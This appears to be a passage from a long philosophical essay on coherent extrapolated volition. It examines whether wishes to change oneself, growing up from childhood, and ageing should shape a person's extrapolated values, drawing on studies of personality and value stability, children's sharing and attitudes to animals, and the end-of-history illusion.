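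A harmful wish can meet both conditions too. Watson describes a man who believes that his sexual desires are the work of the devil and prove that his nature is corrupt. This man thinks he would lose nothing by being celibate, whereas someone who chooses celibacy because he has decided it would be more fulfilling thinks he is giving up something good for something better.

The order of the improvements matters. If the extrapolation began by removing his sexual desires, as he wishes, he might never want them back. Watson observes that a being without erotic desires could not fully understand why most people value sex, and would find it grotesque. The altered man could then learn that there is no devil and still feel that he had lost nothing. If he learned that there is no devil before his desires were removed, he might no longer want to lose them.

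A wish to change oneself needs the same correction as any other want before anyone acts on it. Yudkowsky allows for this when he says that people may want things they wouldn't want to want if they knew more. But knowing more will not correct every such wish. A man who doesn't believe in the devil may want to lose his sexual desire because he finds sex degrading, and he may still find it degrading after learning all the facts and thinking carefully about where the feeling came from. Anyone who overruled him then would be relying on their own idea of a good life.

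Many wishes to change oneself come from other people. Watson gives the example of someone who was brought up to believe that divorce is always wrong and is still averse to it, despite seeing no justification for staying married. The aversion resembles a value because it comes with guilt and moral language, but it conflicts with the person's own judgement. Similarly, a quiet woman who grew up in a family of salespeople may feel guilty about not being more outgoing while seeing nothing wrong with being quiet. An extrapolation that made her outgoing would fulfil her family's wish rather than her own.

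Yet a borrowed wish can become a person's own. Frankfurt argues that a trait or attitude is someone's own if they now take responsibility for it, however they came to have it. If wishes learned from others didn't count, hardly anyone would have wishes of their own. Someone who learned from a grandmother to admire patience, and still admires it, has as good a claim to the wish to be patient as if they had thought of it themselves.

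Awkwardly, LessWrong's rule against influences that change a mind without giving it a reason applies to changes made during the extrapolation but does not undo earlier ones. If a controlling parent has taught a man to despise his own ambition, and he now does so wholeheartedly, Frankfurt's view implies that the contempt is his. He could learn during the extrapolation how he acquired it, and that might change his mind, but the extrapolation can't assume that he would have been ambitious with different parents.

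### What people would change in themselves

Fred's hope to stop hating is unusually ambitious. Most people want to change something about themselves, but kindness and honesty are not usually their priorities. Reynolds (2020), writing for the British Psychological Society, cites a study in which 78% of people wanted more of at least one of five broad traits: extraversion, emotional stability, conscientiousness, agreeableness and openness to experience.

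Jessie Sun and Geoffrey Goodwin asked 800 people to rate their own traits and say how much they wanted to change each one. They put the same questions to 958 others who knew these people well. As they report in *Do People Want to Be More Moral?* (2020), people had less desire to change traits such as honesty, compassion and fairness than traits such as anxiety, sociability and productiveness. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for current trait levels, so it was not just because people already thought themselves honest and kind.

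People generally wanted more improvement in traits where they rated themselves worse, but this link was weaker for moral traits. So someone who admits to being anxious is fairly likely to want to be calmer, but admitting to being unfair is a weaker sign of wanting to be fairer.

According to London Business School's summary of earlier research, people want others to be good but seem less interested in developing their own goodness. However, acquaintances who rated people also had less desire to see moral traits change, and they wanted smaller changes overall than the people they rated wanted for themselves. The acquaintances may have valued goodness in their friends and thought their friends were already good enough.

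Leach and Iyer (2023), in a review of research on moral self-improvement, suggest that people's desire to see themselves as consistent and already good can overpower their desire to improve. Planning to become better challenges both beliefs. If this is right, an extrapolation that gave people more self-knowledge might increase their desire for moral change by making their faults harder to overlook.

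When people think about becoming more moral, they often expect to benefit. Sun, Wilt, Meindl and colleagues (2023) asked 1,818 participants in two studies to describe one change that would make them more moral, and why they might make it. According to PsyPost (2023), participants were motivated more by benefits to themselves than by benefits to others. The studies measured how motivated people felt to make these changes, but did not test whether they were trying to make them.

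Willingness to change also depends on the method. Riis, Simmons and Goodwin (2008), in *Preferences for Enhancement Pharmaceuticals*, asked young, healthy people about drugs that would enhance their social, emotional and mental abilities. Participants were much more reluctant to enhance traits they considered fundamental to who they were. Mind Hacks' *Fearing pharmaceutical modifications* (2008) ranks the nineteen traits from least fundamental (reflexes and rote memory) to most fundamental (empathy and kindness), with self-control exactly in the middle. The concern participants mentioned most was authenticity.

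Someone who refuses a kindness pill may still hope to become kinder by raising children or getting over an old grievance. People ranked social comfort as fairly fundamental and were reluctant to take a drug for it, but in Sun and Goodwin's study sociability was one of the traits that people wanted to change more. Although the participants and questions differed, part of the reluctance is probably about the pill rather than the change itself. Extrapolating someone's volition doesn't involve giving them a pill, but a person who thinks a kinder version of themselves would no longer be "me" may also doubt that version's advice.

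Riis and colleagues also found that wording mattered. When advertising slogans presented the drugs as enabling a person's fundamental self instead of enhancing it, people became more interested in changing fundamental traits and no longer preferred to change less fundamental ones. A woman might therefore turn down a drug described as increasing her confidence, but accept the same drug described as letting her natural confidence show. An extrapolator who asked her only once could mistake the slogan's effect on her answer for what she wants.

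### How far this step moves people

If people mainly want to be calmer, more sociable and more productive, this step will often help them do things they already find appealing. In an invented example, a woman scores each option for appeal and dread, and wants to do it if the appeal is greater. She wishes she were less anxious, so the extrapolation reduces her dread of everything by a fifth.

| Option | Appeal | Dread | Result now | Result with a fifth less dread |
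|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's wedding | 8 | 3.0 | +5.0 | +5.6 |
| An evening class | 5 | 5.5 | −0.5 | +0.6 |
| A job abroad | 7 | 8.0 | −1.0 | +0.6 |
| A parachute jump | 2 | 9.0 | −7.0 | −5.2 |

A modest change in one trait reverses two of the four decisions, one of which could change the rest of her life. The distance is still short, because she already liked the idea of the job and could easily understand why a calmer version of herself would take it. If her dread fell by only a tenth, though, she would take the class but stay at home. Her friends, who may want her to change less than she wants to, could therefore predict a different life for her.

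Changes in moral traits are more likely to alter what a person wants for its own sake. Becoming less anxious might not stop Fred from killing Steve, but if he were less hateful, he would not want Steve dead. People express less desire for moral change, so this step will probably change their ends less than Fred's case suggests. But these surveys measure only what people wish for now, and someone who becomes slightly kinder may then wish to be kinder still.

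## Growing up: what extrapolating a young child would involve

An adult who wishes to be kinder already has some idea of what kindness is, but a six-month-old baby has no wishes about its character. Yudkowsky doubted that a baby's mind contains even the idea of becoming an ordinary adult, an idea that comes from its genes and parents. If an AI looked only at the baby's mind, gave it more knowledge and made it think faster, the result might be what Yudkowsky called a "super-infant", a very capable mind that had left the usual path to human adulthood.

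Suppose a baby wants milk, warmth, familiar faces and relief from discomfort. Knowing more would show it better ways to get these things, and thinking faster would help it plan. Neither would obviously make it want to learn a trade or keep a promise. Becoming more the person it wishes to be would change nothing, because it doesn't wish to be any particular kind of person. But babies are also curious and strongly attached to people, which might lead a cleverer baby towards something like an ordinary human life.

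Yudkowsky used the case to argue against an AI that starts by satisfying each individual's own extrapolated volition. Such an AI would ignore everyone else's hopes for the baby unless the baby's volition included taking them into account. He thought diverting infants from becoming human would be following philosophy "off a cliff", but he didn't think the moral answer was obvious. People in the thirty-second century, used to much stranger minds, might see nothing wrong with letting infants go their own way.

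### What a requirement to grow up adds

The 2004 paper suggests, as an alternative, that humanity might define a range of acceptable starting minds and require any mind outside it to grow until it falls within that range. A six-year-old would then have to grow to eighteen before deciding where to go from there. Yudkowsky treats it as a separate question whether an older and wiser mind could choose to go back to being six.

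Much of what growing up would add to a six-year-old's volition comes from outside the child. The child did not choose eighteen as the age at which their wishes start to count. Their genes will determine much of how their body and brain develop, while their family, school and friends will supply a language, habits and opinions. The child also has to grow up whether they want to or not, because other people's extrapolated volitions require it. Growing up would create most of the child's views about their life, whereas an adult who grows up further already has such views.

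Requiring a baby's extrapolation to reach ordinary adulthood fits awkwardly with another passage in the paper. Yudkowsky writes that an extrapolation has to start from a person's current self, and that a volition cannot reach down "like a skyhook" to lift it. A person can ask what definition of wisdom they would choose if they knew more, and then what definition that slightly wiser self would choose, but they can't start with the wisdom they hope to reach. A baby's extrapolation may never lead to ordinary adulthood by such steps, so requiring it to do so looks a lot like using a skyhook.

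The requirement could also build mistakes into the extrapolation. Yudkowsky lists ordinary practices that later generations might regard as crimes, and his first example is sending children to school. An extrapolation that put a six-year-old through twelve years of school could therefore rely on a practice that the resulting adult would condemn.

### Facts, growth and hindsight

Yudkowsky advised people not to extrapolate a friend's volition further than the friend would readily accept, because people are unreliable at it and too inclined to interfere. He noted that society recognises parents and children as a dangerous exception. Parents often act on what they think a child would want if the child had more sense. They can work this out in at least three ways: by explaining the facts to the child, by waiting for the child to grow up, or by considering what the grown-up child will wish the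 parents had done.

Suppose Nina is five, wants sweets at every meal, and never wants to leave home. Her parents explain that sugar damages teeth. She still loves sweets, but now she wants to brush her teeth afterwards. She also thinks leaving home means never seeing her parents again. When she learns that grown-up children come back to visit, the idea frightens her less, though she would still rather stay. These changes are short-distance because she can follow each explanation.

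If her parents wait until she is eighteen, Nina may prefer coffee to sweets and be desperate to study in another city. But she would want these things for her life at eighteen, and it would be cruel to give her coffee and a room in a student house when she is five.

In the third method, the older Nina says what she should have had at five. Like Railton's informed adviser, she has to consider someone in a different situation from her own. She might choose sweets on Saturdays, a good dentist and a home with her parents.

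| Method | What Nina wants to eat | Where she wants to live |
|---|---|---|
| No extrapolation | Sweets at every meal | At home for ever |
| Explain the facts at five | Sweets, followed by brushing her teeth | At home, with less fear of leaving one day |
| Let her grow to eighteen | Coffee and the occasional chocolate | In another city |
| Ask her at eighteen about herself at five | Sweets on Saturdays | At home until she is older |

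The last two rows describe the same young woman's opinions, but her parents would treat a five-year-old very differently depending on which row they followed. On where to live, hindsight is closer than growth to what the child wants now, because Nina at five and Nina at eighteen agree about the next ten years and disagree only about "for ever".

In *Saplings or Caterpillars?*, an essay on children's well-being, Tomlin (2018) distinguishes between two aspects of childhood, being new to the world and having a child's body and mind. This distinction helps explain why facts alone change so little. Explaining things to Nina makes the world less new to her, but she still considers each fact with the mind of a five-year-old. She may believe her parents when they say she will one day want to leave, but be no more able to imagine it than before.

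Adults, in turn, can have trouble recalling what their childhood experiences were like. Tomlin remembers being frightened at four when his father shaved off his beard, but when he tries to recall the fear, he immediately starts using ideas and words he didn't have then. The older Nina may remember sobbing over a broken biscuit and find it funny. Even though it happened to her, she could underestimate how much the biscuit mattered to her at the time.

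### What children expect to want

Asking Nina now what she will want when she grows up would be simpler, but her answer may depend on her age. According to *An Ownership-Advantage in Preschoolers' Future-Oriented Thinking*, five-year-olds understand that they will prefer adult things in the future, while three-year-olds say they will still prefer children's things.

In one set of experiments, psychologists showed children pairs of items, such as Kool-Aid and coffee, or Play-Doh and crossword puzzles. Some children said which item they would like best when they were "all grown up". Others answered for a grown-up stranger, or for another child their age once that child had grown up. The researchers counted only pairs in which the child chose the childish item when asked about the present, so that a child who already liked coffee could not give the right answer by accident. A child who guessed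 would choose the adult item half the time.

| Whose preference the child predicted | Adult item chosen at age 3 | At age 4 | At age 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An adult's, now | 63% | 64% | 90% |
| Another child's, when grown up | 48% | 83% | 94% |
| The child's own, when grown up | 36% | 50% | 90% |

The four-year-olds usually predicted that another child would grow up to prefer coffee, so they evidently knew what adults like and understood that a child's tastes can change. But they were no better than chance at predicting this for themselves. The researchers suggest that children's present desires interfere when they predict their own future preferences. Some of the groups were small (only 12 three-year-olds, 13 four-year-olds and 8 five-year-olds predicted for another child), but an earlier experiment with 120 children found the same difficulty. In that experiment, three-year-olds chose the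 adult item for a grown-up stranger 68% of the time and for their own future selves 28% of the time.

This suggests that a parent who wants a four-year-old's opinion on growing up might do better to ask about another child. The answer would still only predict what adults typically like. If a boy insists that he will always prefer Kool-Aid, his answer counts as wrong in the experiment, but it may turn out to be true of him.

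Children also find some parts of adult life easier to foresee than others. *An Ownership-Advantage* reports that 120 preschoolers were better at saying which objects they would own as adults than which they would like. A girl might therefore expect to own a coffee pot one day but not to enjoy coffee. If she says she never wants to change, she may be describing her present tastes rather than rejecting later ones, which she has not yet imagined having.

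### A rule that children accept before they follow it

Growing up would be easy to count as an improvement if it only helped children live by standards they already held. Sharing is a good test, because young children say they should share and then often don't. In *I Should but I Won't*, Smith, Blake and Harris (2013) studied this gap in children aged three to eight at the Boston Museum of Science. Each child received four scented stickers in their favourite colour. Some could put any number in an envelope for another child who would visit later. Others only said how many they should share, and a third group, in a second study, predicted how many they would share given the chance.

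| Age | Stickers children said they should share | Stickers they predicted they would share | Stickers they actually shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–4 | 1.76 | 0.94 | 0.50 |
| 5–6 | 2.00 | 1.37 | 1.15 |
| 7–8 | 2.00 | 2.09 | 1.71 |

Children of every age thought that they, like other children, should share about half of their stickers. But the youngest gave away only one in eight, and only the oldest came close to an equal split. The younger children didn't expect others to be selfish. Three- and four-year-olds guessed that another child had given them an average of 2.82 of the four stickers, though this may have been wishful thinking.

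A lack of willpower doesn't seem to explain the gap either. Smith and colleagues had the children who could share play two games that required self-control. In one, they had to say "night" to a picture of the sun and "day" to a picture of the moon. In the other, they had to obey a toy bear and ignore a toy dragon. Once the researchers took age into account, doing well at the first game did not predict sharing, and doing well at the second had no relationship with sharing at all. The children's predictions are stronger evidence, because younger children correctly expected to keep most of the stickers. They were not planning to be fair and then giving in to temptation.

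The reasons children gave did change with age. When explaining what they had actually done, 20% of the youngest children whose answers the researchers could classify mentioned fairness or kindness, compared with 81% of the oldest. The rest talked about what they or the other child wanted. Smith and colleagues conclude that children know the rule by three but give it more weight as they grow. They acknowledge that the link between reasons and behaviour could have other explanations. Also, only 11 three- and four-year-olds had real stickers to share.

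In Yudkowsky's terms, neither more facts nor more self-control would be likely to make a typical four-year-old share. She already knows the rule, and self-control wouldn't help because she doesn't intend to share. Growing up probably would make her share, and since she already says she should, the change looks like an improvement by her own standards. But she may only be repeating what adults have told her, without wishing to be someone who shares. In that case, the wish to be fair comes later, as part of her upbringing.

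### When growing up replaces a value

Attitudes to animals seem to move the other way. According to *Reasoning to Justify Eating Animals Varies With Age*, Wilks and colleagues found that American children aged five to nine were about as likely to save dogs and pigs as humans in moral dilemmas, while adults would save one human rather than a hundred pigs. Other researchers have repeated the finding in Poland. The same paper describes a British study by McGuire, Palmer and Faber in which children aged nine to eleven thought eating animals less acceptable than adults did. The children were also more likely to class farm animals as pets rather than food, and thought pigs deserved better treatment.

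Children and adults also differ over uses of animals besides food. *Attitudes of Young Adults toward Animals*, a paper on high-school students in Belgium and the Netherlands, cites research in which most children opposed hunting, zoos, circus animals and the use of animals for leather. It describes adults as taking a more practical view, based on how useful animals are.

These studies compare children with adults alive at the same time, so they don't show that any particular child changed. Today's nine-year-olds might keep more of their concern for pigs than their parents did. But most adults in these countries presumably felt much the same way when they were children. If so, growing up has replaced one of their values rather than helping them live up to it.

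The adults could be right. A six-year-old who would save a dog before a stranger may not understand how much the stranger has to lose, such as decades of plans and a family that depends on him. Adults also know more about what pigs can and can't do. If facts like these explained the difference, teaching them to children should make the children agree with adults.

They may not explain all of it. *Are the folk utilitarian about animals?* reports that people give humans more moral protection even when the animals have greater mental abilities or the humans can no longer suffer. The paper suggests that people simply favour their own species, though it can't completely rule out other explanations. Some of what adults believe about animals also seems to come from wanting to eat them. *Reasoning to Justify Eating Animals* cites research showing that adults who oppose harming animals play down the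 intelligence and feelings of the ones they farm, and defend ranking some animals above others as "natural".

So two parts of Yudkowsky's formula may change what a child wants in opposite directions. A girl who wants pigs to live might learn as she grows up that eating bacon is normal. Learning more about pigs, or reading the arguments that Schwitzgebel and colleagues gave their students, might then move her part of the way back to her earlier view. An extrapolation that treated the ordinary adult view as the more mature one would count the first change and could easily miss the second.

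Whether a value has changed also depends on how one describes it. In an online discussion of how values change with age, one commenter contrasts wanting as much ice cream as possible with later wanting to read books. Described more generally, the child wanted to have fun and the adult still does. Nina's move from sweets to coffee fits this description well, but the case of the pigs is harder to describe this way. One could say that the girl always wanted to be kind to everyone who matters, and that she counted pigs as a child but doesn't as an adult. This description keeps her general wish but leaves out what it meant to her.

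### When the upbringing produces the judge

Adults often settle disputes with children by saying "you'll thank me later", and they are often right, but the way they raise a child also affects what the child will grow up to be thankful for. Suppose that Nina's parents own a bakery. They could raise her to take it over, or they could encourage her to travel and study. If they raise her to take over the bakery, she may become a contented baker who is grateful for her roots. If they encourage her to travel and study, she may become an engineer in another country who is grateful that nobody tied her to the shop. She would approve of her upbringing in both cases, so her parents can't use her later approval to decide how to raise her.

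A grimmer version comes from an online argument about an imaginary species whose adults eat some of their children. One participant asked whether eating children would be acceptable if one could predict with certainty that a child would grow up to endorse the practice. Another replied that the adult has an obvious reason to see things differently, because it knows it wasn't eaten. Making the child smarter and telling it the truth would be legitimate, but turning a child whose fate is undecided into a survivor changes what it has at stake. Ordinary childhoods have milder forms of this problem, as when people who thrived at a harsh boarding school are more likely to speak at its reunions than people who left at twelve.

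One response is the philosopher Joel Feinberg's argument that children have a right to an open future, meaning that adults should not close off important choices before children are old enough to make them. On this view, Nina's parents can teach her to bake but should keep her in school, so that she can later decide for herself whether she wants the shop.

But no upbringing leaves everything open. Becoming an excellent violinist usually takes years of practice that a child could have spent playing football, and a child who tries a little of everything may not become excellent at anything. Some ways of life also depend on growing up in them. A girl whose parents carefully present their religion as one option among many will not have the same faith as a girl who has never thought of it as an option. And an adult raised to value choice will probably be glad she had choices, so her approval of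 an open upbringing is doubtful for the same reason as the baker's approval of hers.

Another response is to ask several possible adults instead of one. The baker and the engineer disagree about the shop, but both would probably say that Nina should have had a dentist, enough sleep and parents who listened to her. Their agreement is better evidence than either one's approval alone, because it does not depend on which of the two upbringings she had. It could still reflect something both upbringings share, such as a culture in which nearly everyone eats meat. There is spread in the extrapolation where they disagree, probably including on the shop.

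A person's upbringing doesn't fully determine whether they approve of it. Plenty of adults criticise how their parents raised them, some only after learning how other families live. An extrapolation could show the baker what her parents did to keep her at home and what she might have done instead. If she remained grateful, her approval would count for more, although her parents would still have helped shape how she judged the evidence.

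The participant who objected to asking survivors preferred to avoid adults altogether and to count a child's preference if the child would still hold it after becoming smarter, by some process other than ageing, and having time to reflect. This keeps the parents from influencing the extrapolation, though they will already have influenced the child. It might work fairly well with a seven-year-old, who already has friends, a language and some sense of fairness, but with a newborn it leads back to the super-infant.

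### Whether a child would be wise to refuse

In an online discussion of CEV, one commenter accepted that extrapolated people would do things their original selves would reject, but pointed out that the same is true of growing up. The commenter wasn't sure that a seven-year-old would be wise to reject puberty, or that adults would be wise to take a pill that stopped their preferences from ever changing. So a difference between what a person wants now and what they would want after extrapolation is not clearly a reason to reject the extrapolation.

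Another commenter thought the comparison failed because adulthood is well understood and many people have experienced it, whereas an AI's extrapolation would lead somewhere completely new that perhaps only the AI would understand. The first commenter conceded this difference and agreed that the analogy doesn't prove much. But adulthood is familiar only to adults. A seven-year-old has to take their word for what it is like, much as an adult would have to take the AI's word, although the child can at least watch many adults and see how their lives are going.

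Tomlin makes the question more concrete with two cases. Erin takes pills that prevent her from growing up, and at 55 she still has a child's body and mind, though people look after her well. Dane takes pills that speed up his development, and at six he is a fully grown man. Tomlin's first reaction is that both have been harmed, but he then notices that much of their trouble comes from being unusual. Erin's friends keep outgrowing her, and Dane has little in common with people who had a full childhood. If a whole generation grew up as fast as Dane, Tomlin suspects that their parents might lose out most.

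Tomlin then compares two views of children. On one, a child is like a sapling, a smaller and weaker version of the adult, and the same standards apply to both. By those standards, he thinks, children are badly off. Other people control almost everything children do, and children are often miserable and care deeply about things that don't matter. He gives the example of a girl who cried because the polka-dot shirt she had asked to wear had polka dots on it. In Yudkowsky's terms, she was muddled, since no shirt would have satisfied her.

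On the other view, which Tomlin leans towards, a child is like a caterpillar, and what makes life go well is fundamentally different for a child and an adult. Turning a child into an adult is then neither good nor bad in itself for the individual. Tomlin allows an exception where the change is against someone's wishes and getting what they wish is part of what is good for them. He is writing about well-being, but the distinction also applies to volition. Nina's adult wants may be better versions of the ones she has at five if she is like a sapling, but if she is like a caterpillar, they may be good wants for an adult to have without being improved versions of the ones she has now.

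Learning to share is more like a sapling growing, because the older child does more of what the younger one already says is right. Coming to care about pigs is more like a caterpillar becoming a butterfly. A single child therefore seems to change in both ways, and anyone extrapolating her volition would have to consider each of her wants separately.

Puberty is also a hard case for the rules about which changes an extrapolation may include. LessWrong excludes influences that alter a mind without giving the person a reason, as hormones do. No argument will change the mind of a seven-year-old boy who finds love stories boring, but a few years later he may find them fascinating. Yudkowsky's 2004 formula can include this change because it lets people grow up further. Arbital's later list drops growing up as a separate item. Under that list, a seven-year-old could learn everything an AI could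 teach him about being an adult, understand it as well as a seven-year-old can, and still not want to become one.

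## Growing older: what a thirty-year-old's later values might be

At thirty, Nina has a job, a partner and firm opinions. She has a point of view that she had not yet developed at five, but she may live another fifty years. If her values are likely to be very different at sixty, some of that change might belong in her extrapolated volition now.

Psychologists study such changes by giving people the same questionnaire years apart and calculating rank-order stability, the correlation between their scores at the two ages. A correlation of 1 means people keep the same positions relative to one another, so whoever cared most about tradition still does, while a correlation of 0 means the first scores don't help predict the second.

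### Values and personality over time

*Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood* (Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues, 2016) followed 270 people through their twenties and asked them three times, at four-year intervals, about ten basic values such as security and achievement. The correlations between successive answers averaged 0.69 over the first four years and 0.77 over the next four. Teenagers seem less settled, with correlations between 0.30 and 0.56 over three years in *Stability and change of basic personal values in mid-to-late adolescence* (Vecchione, Spagnolo and Daniel).

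The study of people in their twenties also compared how each person ranked the ten values. For three-quarters of them, the rankings at the start and end of the first four years correlated above 0.45. The other quarter had less stable priorities, and some of them might have chosen differently between a safe job and an exciting one at 24 than at the start.

Milfont, Milojev and Sibley (2016), in *Values Stability and Change in Adulthood*, studied a national sample of 3,962 adults aged 25 to 75 and found that their values were highly stable over three years. The exception was the value women placed on conservation (security, tradition and conformity), which was most stable at age 50 and less so after that.

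None of these studies lasted more than eight years. Researchers have followed personality traits for much longer, but traits describe how a person typically thinks, feels and acts, which may differ from what they consider important. Traits are still a reasonable substitute for values, since *Ethics-Relevant Values in Adulthood* reports that values were nearly as stable as traits over three years. According to Bleidorn (2022), correlations between earlier and later trait scores typically fall between 0.40 and 0.60, depending on people's ages and the time between tests.

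*Sixteen Going on Sixty-Six* (Damian, Spengler and colleagues, 2019) compared how 1,795 Americans described their own personalities in high school and 50 years later. The correlations between the two descriptions averaged 0.23, or 0.31 after the researchers corrected for measurement error. Depending on the trait, between 20% and 60% of people had changed by more than error could easily explain.

A Scottish study covered an even longer period and found less stability. *Personality Stability From Age 14 to Age 77 Years* (Harris, Brett and colleagues, 2016) used teachers' ratings of 14-year-olds from around 1950 on six characteristics, such as perseverance and self-confidence. At 77, 174 of these people rated themselves, and a friend or relative also rated most of them. No characteristic showed a clear positive correlation across the 63 years. A more complex model, which adjusted for differences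 between the groups of raters, found some stability in moods (0.26) and possibly in conscientiousness (0.22).

Damian and colleagues object that the Scottish study used a single question for each characteristic and different raters at the two ages. At 77, people's ratings of themselves correlated at only 0.26 to 0.48 with other people's ratings of them. A teacher's earlier rating could therefore hardly agree closely with the same person's self-rating at 77, even if the person had not changed.

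Both long studies also began in adolescence, so they cover much of the period of growing up. Harris and colleagues describe two earlier studies that are closer to Nina's situation. In one, Harvard graduates' scores on three traits at about 22 and about 67 correlated at between 0.19 and 0.38. In the other, men took a personality test in 1947 and again thirty years later, at an average age of 77, and their scores on its various scales correlated at between 0.28 and 0.74. Nina's traits at thirty are probably more settled than the graduates' were at 22, but less settled than the other men's were in their late forties.

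### From correlations to the size of a change

A correlation can be converted into a typical amount of change. Suppose that x is a person's score at the first age and y is their score at the second, both on a scale where the average is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. If r is the correlation between the two, then:

variance of (y − x) = 1 + 1 − 2r = 2(1 − r)

typical change = √(2(1 − r))

A correlation of 0.7 between people's earlier and later scores gives a typical change of 0.77 standard deviations, and a correlation of 0.3 gives 1.18. If changes follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of people change by less than the typical amount.

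| Comparison | Correlation | Typical change | Chance that someone in the top half stays there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values, first four years of the study of people in their twenties | 0.69 | 0.79 | 74% |
| Values, next four years | 0.77 | 0.68 | 78% |
| Personality from high school to 50 years later | 0.23 | 1.24 | 57% |
| The same, corrected for error | 0.31 | 1.17 | 60% |
| Two strangers | 0 | 1.41 | 50% |

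Even after the correction, a typical person in their sixties differed from their teenage self on a given trait about five-sixths as much as two strangers differ from each other. This figure measures how much the person changed, not distance in Yudkowsky's sense.

Part of any measured change is noise, which makes people's answers differ even after two weeks. If answers to a values questionnaire correlate at only 0.8 over that gap, the formula gives a typical change of 0.63 even when nobody's values have changed. Dividing the observed correlation by 0.8 corrects for this. The correction raises the later figure for people in their twenties from 0.77 to about 0.96 and cuts the typical change from 0.68 to 0.27.

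Over decades, the correction could make a large difference. If Nina's values changed independently every four years at the rate implied by 0.77, her scores at 30 and 62 would correlate at 0.77⁸, or 0.12, so her present scores would barely predict her later ones. At the corrected rate, the correlation would be 0.74. Real changes probably don't accumulate so simply. Damian and colleagues cite an estimate that correlations for traits first measured in adolescence level off at about 0.20 instead of falling to zero.

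The formula also misses any change that everyone shares. If everyone cared exactly one standard deviation more about security at sixty than at thirty, their ranking would stay the same, the correlation would be 1, and the formula would give a typical change of zero. Adding the square of the shared shift, m, fixes this:

total typical change = √(2(1 − r) + m²)

In the American study, average trait scores shifted by about half a standard deviation toward greater maturity over the 50 years. Combining this shift with individual change, based on the corrected correlation, gives a total of √(1.38 + 0.25), or 1.28 standard deviations. For values, Vecchione and colleagues found that conservation, concern for others and power became more important to people during their twenties, while achievement became less important. Shared changes like these add no spread to an extrapolation because they are predictable,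 but individual changes do unless something about the person explains them.

### Attitudes that change and change back

Someone who changes their answer in one survey may change it back in the next. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, tested how often this happens using 183 questions about attitudes and behaviour that the General Social Survey had asked the same Americans three times over four years. If people have a usual answer and occasionally stray from it, their first and second answers should predict the third equally well. If they change their minds for good, the second answer should predict the third better than the first does.

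One question was whether a woman should be able to have a legal abortion if she became pregnant from rape. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If all of them had settled views and the changes were temporary, about 129 should have given the new answer again in the third interview, but 147 did. Kiley and Vaisey conclude that only about 18 people, less than 1% of the sample, showed evidence of lasting change. This may be slightly low. The results are also consistent with 37 people, still less than 2%, changing for good while the other 220 split evenly between the old and new answers.

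For 40% of the questions, they found no evidence of lasting change. For several others, including political ideology and whether most people can be trusted, the evidence disappeared after age 30. For most questions, they estimate that less than 1% of people make a lasting change in any two-year period. At a constant 1% rate, Nina would have about a 14% chance of changing her mind for good on a given question by the time she was sixty.

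That may underestimate how much people change over a lifetime. Lersch (2023), in *Change in Personal Culture over the Life Course*, points out that the evidence for stability comes from short studies and conflicts with growing evidence of change after major life transitions. Kiley and Vaisey's method also can't detect a shift that moves everyone's answers in the same direction.

Some of the lasting changes they did find weren't changes in what people wanted. The question about confidence in the executive branch's leadership showed the strongest evidence of lasting change, mainly because a new president took office between two of the interviews. Similarly, if the government doubled its road budget, Nina could start saying that it spends too much on roads while wanting the same roads as before. People's views on gay rights probably did change, at a time when prominent politicians were changing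 theirs. An extrapolator would still need to know whether these people had heard better arguments or had mainly followed their party.

### How much change people expect

People may think they have finished changing when they haven't. In *The End of History Illusion*, Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) studied more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68, most recruited through the website of a French television programme. In one study, 7,519 people rated their present personality. Half then answered as they would have ten years earlier, and the others as they expected to in ten years.

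The researchers compared the predictions of people at one age with the memories of people ten years older. For example, thirty-year-olds predicted how much they would change by forty, and forty-year-olds recalled how much they had changed since thirty. The predicted changes were smaller than the remembered ones, and the same was true when other participants were asked about their values or about preferences such as their favourite food and best friend. In another study, people said they would pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite band perform in ten years, but only $80 to see the band that was their favourite ten years ago perform in the coming week.

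Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, objects that the study relied on people's memories instead of measuring how they had changed, so the forty-year-olds might have exaggerated how different they used to be. For personality, Quoidbach and colleagues checked this against an American survey that had tested the same adults about ten years apart. The survey's two tests correlated at 0.52, almost the same as the 0.51 between present and remembered personalities in the French sample. Present and predicted personalities correlated more strongly, at 0.65. With these figures, the change formula gives a typical actual change of about 0.98 standard deviations and a predicted one of 0.84. People therefore underestimated the change by only about a seventh, and some of that gap could be measurement error, since the survey's two tests took place years apart while participants gave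 their present and predicted ratings in one sitting.

A gap could also appear even if everyone made the best possible prediction. Suppose Nina rates adventure at 5 out of 7 and is equally likely to rate it at 4 or 6 in ten years. Her best single guess is 5, which counts as predicting no change, though she is certain to change by a point. To get around a similar problem, the researchers asked a separate group how much they had changed or would change "as a person", without asking in what ways. They found a gap too, so the illusion is probably real, though smaller than the main studies imply.

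Later researchers have argued about whether the illusion extends to life satisfaction. Harris and Busseri (2019), in *Is there an ‘end of history illusion’ for life satisfaction?*, followed 2,390 American adults for about 18 years. They concluded that, contrary to the illusion, most people predicted future change accurately or expected too much of it. But about 38% were accurate, 26% expected too much change and 36% expected too little, so one could also say that most were accurate or expected too little.

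In *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think*, Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2020) replied that the main analysis had compared averages, which can hide changes in individuals, just as the average height of all the elevators in a skyscraper stays about the same while each elevator goes up and down. When they reanalysed the survey, they found that people's satisfaction had changed by 0.15 points more, on a scale from 0 to 10, than those people had predicted. The difference is small, and measurement error again probably explains part of it.

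*A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change*, which tracked people's values as well as their personality and performance, gives better evidence. Participants underestimated both how much they would change and how much they had changed. In particular, they failed to expect changes for the worse. Nina might therefore imagine herself at sixty as slightly wiser and overlook the possibility that she will be less generous.

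### Choices that change the chooser

Nina doesn't want children. Her friends say she would feel differently if she had one, and they may be right. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience like this transformative, and argues that it can teach a person something they could not have learned any other way and change what they care about most. Nina therefore can't decide by imagining each life and choosing the one she would like better. Parents can tell her they are happy, but they are describing their own lives, and becoming parents may have changed how they judge those lives. Paul suggests that Nina could instead ask whether she wants to discover what parenthood is like and who she would become.

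One objection is that people often know enough to decide whether to have children. If Nina hates noise, needs nine hours' sleep and has spent several miserable weeks looking after her nephews, she has some idea of what to expect. An AI with a detailed model of her mind might predict her reaction to parenthood better than she could. But even a perfect prediction wouldn't settle whether to judge parenthood by her present values or by the ones she would have as a parent.

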